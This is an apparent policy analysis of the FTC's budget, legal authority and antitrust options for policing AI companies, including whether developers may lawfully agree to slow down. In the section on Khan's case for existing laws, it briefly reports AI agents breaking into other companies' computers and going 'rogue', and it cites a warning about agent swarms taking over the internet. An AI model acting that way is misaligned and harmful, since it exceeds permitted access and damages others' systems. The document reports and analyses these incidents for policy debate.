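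A new president who dismissed every Republican commissioner at once could leave nobody to authorize a lawsuit until the Senate confirmed replacements. The Senate will matter before then too. In November 2026 Trump nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, for an open seat. Mufarrige had his hearing on December 1, as the administration hurried to confirm nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Godoy (2026), in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*. A Democratic Senate could refuse later nominees unless Trump also filled the Democratic seats, though he could respond by leaving the commission as it is.

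Presidential control would not remove the legal obstacles Khan faced. A president can order the FTC to write another non-compete rule but cannot give it the authority that a court said it lacked. However, Meador, a Republican, might advance one of Khan's ideas. In September 2026 he described an ambitious plan to use the FTC's own power over unfair methods of competition, which it has rarely invoked, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. If he wins cases using that power, a later Democratic chair could rely on them.

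The change could hurt monopoly cases most. Alston & Bird's *Supreme Court Expands President’s Power to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026) tells businesses to expect enforcement priorities to shift more readily between administrations. A merger challenge may take less than a year, but the Meta case is now in its third presidential administration and the Amazon case in its second. Both survived because each new group of commissioners chose to continue them. A company facing such a suit now has more reason to delay, since the next president can replace the whole commission.

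## What capacity remains for policing AI markets

Whoever controls the FTC needs staff, money, technical expertise, information and legal authority to take on an AI company, and must be willing to use them. The agency's budget fell by a tenth in 2026, and courts have struck down two of Khan's best-known rules. The FTC can still investigate AI companies and sue them one at a time. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and European regulators can do some of what it cannot, but none of them fully replaces it.

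### Staff and money

| Fiscal year | FTC budget | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $351.0 million | |
| 2022 | $376.5 million | +7% |
| 2023 | $430.0 million | +14% |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | −1% |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | None |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | −10% |
| 2027 (requested) | $426.7 million | +11% |

Consumer prices rose by more than a fifth between 2021 and 2026, so the 2026 budget buys less than the one Khan inherited.

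The FTC proposed the 2026 cut itself. National Law Review's *FTC's Proposed Budget Trims Staff* (2025) reports that the plan removed 51 positions from competition work and 32 from consumer protection. Twenty-five of the 51 came from the office that handles premerger filings and the programme that challenges mergers. Congress approved funding for 1,100 positions, according to National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). The agency had employed about 1,300 people in late 2024.

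The cut came in a year when the number of reported mergers rose by 27%. By June 2026 Ferguson wanted the funding restored. He told MLex (2026) that lawsuits were expensive and that he needed to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals.

Companies pay a fee when they file for merger review, but a merger boom does not pay for more FTC staff because Congress fixes the agency's total spending. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* projects that fees will cover 71% of that total. If companies pay more in fees, taxpayers contribute less.

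Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, equivalent to the FTC's entire 2026 budget about every two days. Most of that money buys chips and buildings rather than lawyers, so the comparison exaggerates Meta's advantage in court. But the FTC has to spread its competition staff, about 600 people in its 2027 budget request, across the whole economy. Besides Meta and Amazon, the agency is suing the tractor maker Deere and the companies that manage drug benefits. It brought 14 antitrust actions in fiscal 2025, five of which went to litigation.

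The same budget has to cover new duties. Congress has told the FTC to act against websites that fail to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. The agency has also made a priority of what it calls censorship by large technology companies.

### Expertise, information and will

Khan created an Office of Technology in February 2023 so that the FTC's lawyers could work with engineers and data scientists. She told Krugman (2026), in *Lina Khan on AI and More*, that the agency had tried to understand each layer of the AI industry, from chips and cloud computing to models and the apps built on them. It wanted to know whether a company that controlled one layer could use it to control the next. The office still exists but has always been small.

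The FTC cannot easily compete for people who know how to train advanced models. Federal rules cap most civil servants' salaries at just under $200,000, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025. Although the agency doesn't need to build models, it needs people who can check the technical reasons companies give for their conduct, such as Microsoft's justification for how its software runs on other clouds.

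Lawyers are leaving too. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division said applicants no longer needed the experience the division used to require. He presented this as good news for young lawyers, but a new lawyer may take years to learn how to run a monopoly trial.

The FTC is better equipped to gather information. It can still compel companies to provide it through 6(b) orders and civil investigative demands, and it has used both on AI companies since Khan left. Its main blind spot is deals that companies do not have to report, such as the investments and hiring agreements that have replaced many AI mergers.

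The FTC's willingness to police AI markets is harder to measure than the rest of its capacity. Under Ferguson, it has sued Amazon again, continued the Microsoft investigation and sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. But in its budget request it asks for money to "effectively pursue President Trump's agenda", and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss commissioners who pursue a different agenda.

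### Two rules that courts struck down

The FTC's April 2024 rule would have banned most non-compete clauses, which bound about 30 million American workers by the agency's estimate. In August, Judge Ada Brown of the federal district court in Dallas struck it down nationwide. Section 6(g) of the FTC Act lets the agency make rules to carry out the act, but Brown read that power as covering only rules about the agency's internal procedures. A month earlier, a federal judge in Pennsylvania had reached the opposite conclusion and refused to block the rule.

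In 1973 an appeals court upheld the FTC's power to write competition rules, in a case about octane labels on petrol pumps. A future commission could rely on that decision, but opponents would probably sue in Texas again. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A rule against exclusive contracts between cloud companies and AI developers would therefore face the same challenge as the non-compete rule. The FTC would be safer suing over a particular contract, though a win would bind only the companies in that case.

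The rule on subscriptions failed for a different reason. In October 2024 Khan's FTC issued a "click to cancel" rule, which required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. An appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements took effect. The FTC had authority to regulate deceptive subscriptions, but it hadn't published the early analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives required when a rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

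The FTC first estimated that its rule would cost less than the $100 million threshold. But it estimated that about 106,000 businesses sold such subscriptions, so an average cost of $943 each was enough to reach that total. A judge at the agency found that the rule would cost more than $100 million. The FTC then published its analysis with the final rule, too late for businesses to comment on it.

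The FTC could correct this mistake by starting again, but better procedures wouldn't give it authority it lacks. It can still sue over subscriptions under older laws, as it did when it won $2.5 billion from Amazon over Prime. In 2025 it also sued Uber and the operators of LA Fitness over similar complaints.

New York City adopted a click-to-cancel rule in July 2026, to take effect in October. Khan, who had helped Mayor Mamdani prepare for office, told Krugman that unwanted subscriptions might cost New Yorkers more than $160 million a year, or about $19 per resident. She described the rule as an example of cities and states filling a gap left by the federal government. National companies may find it simpler to offer every customer the same cancellation button, but the city can't require that outside New York. Cities are also badly placed to regulate AI developers' contracts with cloud companies,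 because those contracts seldom concern one city's residents in particular.

### Khan's case for using existing laws

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, the heads of several AI companies called for new rules and slower development. Khan replied that the government could already act against AI companies under existing laws, and that companies can't be trusted to police themselves. These were her main claims in an essay titled "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants", which she discussed on NPR (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*), and in other statements that autumn.

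Her most original argument relies on a 1934 Supreme Court case about penny sweets. The manufacturer R. F. Keppel sold packets in which a few wrappers hid a penny, so children bought them as a gamble. Honest sweet makers had to copy the scheme or lose customers. The court let the FTC ban the scheme as an unfair method of competition, although it was neither a crime nor a step towards monopoly. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, quotes the court's concern for competitors pushed into a practice "they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

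Khan sees the same pressure in AI. If one developer releases a model without proper testing, its rivals may lose customers unless they cut testing too. An FTC order against the first developer would protect the more careful ones. But everyone could recognize the gamble in *Keppel*, while experts disagree about how much testing an AI model needs. An accusation of reckless haste could so fail for lack of a clear standard, as ambitious Section 5 cases did in the 1980s. The FTC would do better to start with a company that had ignored its own staff's warnings or skipped a test that its competitors routinely run.

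Khan also listed product liability, consumer protection, negligence and other injury claims, public nuisance, and laws against computer break-ins. In ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026), the interviewer George Stephanopoulos objected that AI companies do not intend their agents to go rogue. The lack of intent is a serious problem under the main federal hacking law, which requires intentional access, but less of one under other laws. A company can be negligent without intending harm, and the FTC can show that a practice is unfair without proving intent. Khan answered that a company that repeatedly sees dangerous behaviour but keeps developing its agents in the same way will find it harder to call the next incident an accident. She compared this to FTC cases against companies with poor data security.

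A harder objection is that these laws mostly work after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable if a company leaks a customer list, because it pays for the damage and others take more care. The threat of damages would deter a company less if an accident were large enough to bankrupt it, because it could not pay them. The FTC can seek an order before anyone is injured, but it has no general power to approve AI models before release. Section 5 also usually carries no fine for a first violation.

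Khan accepted part of this objection. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that she also called on Congress to legislate, citing railways, medicines and nuclear power. So she claims that the government should enforce existing laws without waiting for new ones, but not that existing laws are enough.

On self-regulation, Khan pointed out that social media companies had promised to police themselves a decade earlier. She said Meta had since concealed evidence that its products harmed children. AI companies have behaved somewhat better. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving their own agents, and OpenAI delayed a model in September over safety concerns. But a company can drop a voluntary precaution once it becomes expensive. AI leaders signed an accord at the White House that month, which President Trump called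 "morally" binding. The FTC might still treat breaking a promise in the accord as deception.

Khan doubted that it would. She suggested that reports of an FTC investigation of AI companies might be a way for the administration to keep political leverage, and that a credible subpoena was hard to imagine. Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic received the FTC's demands. The demands count against her prediction but not her wider worry, since a president can also use a real investigation as leverage.

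### Can AI companies agree to slow down?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). He asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that developers could slow down together, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others.

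Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without hearing any justification. They assess most others under the rule of reason, which counts only benefits to competition in an agreement's favour. Suppose four developers each plan to release a better model in January and agree to wait until April. Their customers wait three more months for the better models, and none of the four has to cut the price of its old model to compete with a rival's new one.

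A good motive may not save such an agreement. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society defended its ban on engineers competing on price by arguing that such competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court ruled that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, an argument that only Congress can accept.

Much cooperation on AI safety carries less risk:

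| What the developers do | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay a model | Legal, because there is no agreement |
| They jointly ask Congress to require delays | Legal, because the Constitution protects petitions to the government |
| They warn each other about attacks and dangerous flaws | Probably legal if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
| They design a common safety test, and each decides what to do about its results | Probably legal, unless they use the test to shut out a competitor |
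| They agree not to release stronger models before a set date | High risk, and a court might not hear any justification |

Companies can also use safety standards as a pretext for excluding competitors. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit. The manufacturers argued that plastic was dangerous, but they also stood to lose sales to it. Large AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on a safety test that only they could afford.

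Companies have had less official guidance on such questions since December 2024, when Khan's FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines dated from 2000, and the agencies considered them outdated. Under them, the agencies generally did not challenge joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the guidelines without a replacement. The agencies began asking for ideas about new guidance in early 2026.

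Several proposals aim to give AI companies more certainty. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for them in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

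The administration has been hostile to calls for an AI antitrust exemption. Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. His FTC had already acted against an alleged agreement between competitors in September 2025, when it sued the property website Zillow for allegedly paying its rival Redfin to stop competing for rental adverts.

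Khan's allies largely agreed with Ferguson. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the Democratic commissioners Trump dismissed, said the request seemed to be a call for a cartel. He noted that free, open models threaten the companies' business. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

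A slowdown could be both profitable and prudent, so a financial motive would not prove that the danger is imaginary. Whatever the motive, open models weaken the case for a private agreement, because if developers outside it can keep improving their models, the agreement will not protect the companies' profits or the public for long.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested the Justice Department's business review letters, in which the department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room to cooperate under existing law than the debate suggests.

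A review letter would suit a shared safety test, but it would not protect companies from private lawsuits. Its value also depends on trust in the agency that writes it. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that a senior political appointee, Stanley Woodward, took direct charge of the Antitrust Division in the summer of 2026 without a formal announcement.

If a pause is necessary, the government should order it. Officials could decide how long it lasts, and the order would bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. It would also solve the problem Khan sees in *Keppel*, because careful companies would no longer lose business to careless ones. The best argument for a temporary exemption is that Congress might act too slowly, but any exemption should expire quickly and cover only conduct that a public official supervises.

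### States and private plaintiffs

State attorneys general can enforce federal antitrust law and their own consumer protection laws without the FTC's permission, and the president cannot dismiss them. They are already plaintiffs in both pending federal cases against Amazon, so a lenient federal settlement would not necessarily end either one. Colorado and Washington state have also begun to require some companies to submit copies of their federal premerger filings. That does little to help police AI, however, because companies have no filing to copy when a deal escapes the federal requirement.

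The states' main weakness is that most have small antitrust staffs and rely on a few large states or outside law firms for technology cases. They may also disagree with one another, and the Trump administration is trying to override some of their AI laws. The states work best as a check on the FTC or as partners in its cases.

Private plaintiffs have a stronger financial incentive, because federal antitrust law awards them three times their losses. If a delay kept the price of an AI subscription $2 a month too high for three months, 10 million subscribers would lose $60 million, and the companies could owe them $180 million. Private suits can also change a market. In 2023 the games company Epic persuaded a jury that Google had illegally monopolized the distribution of Android apps, and a judge then ordered Google to open its app store to competitors.

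On September 21, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a private suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public calls from several executives for the industry to slow down are not enough, and Amodei's request for permission suggests that he didn't think the companies were free to agree yet. But if the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs may get to see the companies' private communications with each other.

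Private suits are limited as well. Many AI customers have accepted terms that send disputes to arbitration. Under federal law, people who bought from a middleman usually can't recover damages for an overcharge further up the supply chain. A startup that depends on Microsoft or Amazon for computing power may be reluctant to sue its supplier.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union and Britain have gone further towards the system Khan proposed in 2017, in which a dominant platform must deal fairly with the businesses that depend on it. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets obligations in advance for companies designated as "gatekeepers". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for a breach, without having to define a market and prove harm in each case.

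The act covers cloud computing, but its usual tests count users, and a cloud company may serve millions of people who never deal with it directly. The European Commission had therefore designated no cloud service by November 2025, when it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's should qualify anyway. It aimed to finish within about a year. From January 12, 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, bars cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers. That would lower one of the switching costs that FTC staff had identified in the AI partnerships.

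The Digital Markets Act does not list AI models as a separate category, but it can cover AI that a gatekeeper builds into a search engine or an operating system. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features available to its own Gemini.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose similar rules on a company once it finds that the company has "strategic market status". It gave Google that status in search in October 2025, covering the AI summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider both companies for strategic market status.

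British merger law also reaches some deals that American filing rules miss. In 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, although it then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. But in 2025 it concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had not gained enough additional control.

American customers benefit from these rules only if a company changes its product worldwide. Some companies instead offer one version in Europe and another elsewhere, as Meta does with its ad-free subscriptions. European regulators also face political pressure. Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, and in January 2025 the British government replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business.

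### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They could give the FTC clear authority to write competition rules, restore its power to recover money under Section 13(b), and require companies to report acquihires. Trump can veto any such bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override him. Some proposals could attract Republicans who distrust large technology companies, but the platform bill of 2021 never reached a floor vote despite support from both parties.

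Congress can also increase the FTC's budget. The agency wants an extra $43 million for 2027, which would pay for about 180 people at the average cost of about $239,000 a year given in its request. But Democrats would be giving that money to a commission that Trump controls, with no guarantee that it would go to AI cases. They could tie some of it to merger review or the Office of Technology.

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. The House investigation that Khan worked on took 16 months and led to no major law, but it collected internal emails and produced a detailed account of how four companies used their power. A similar investigation of AI companies' cloud contracts could reveal the names and terms that FTC staff had to black out. State attorneys general could use that evidence at once.
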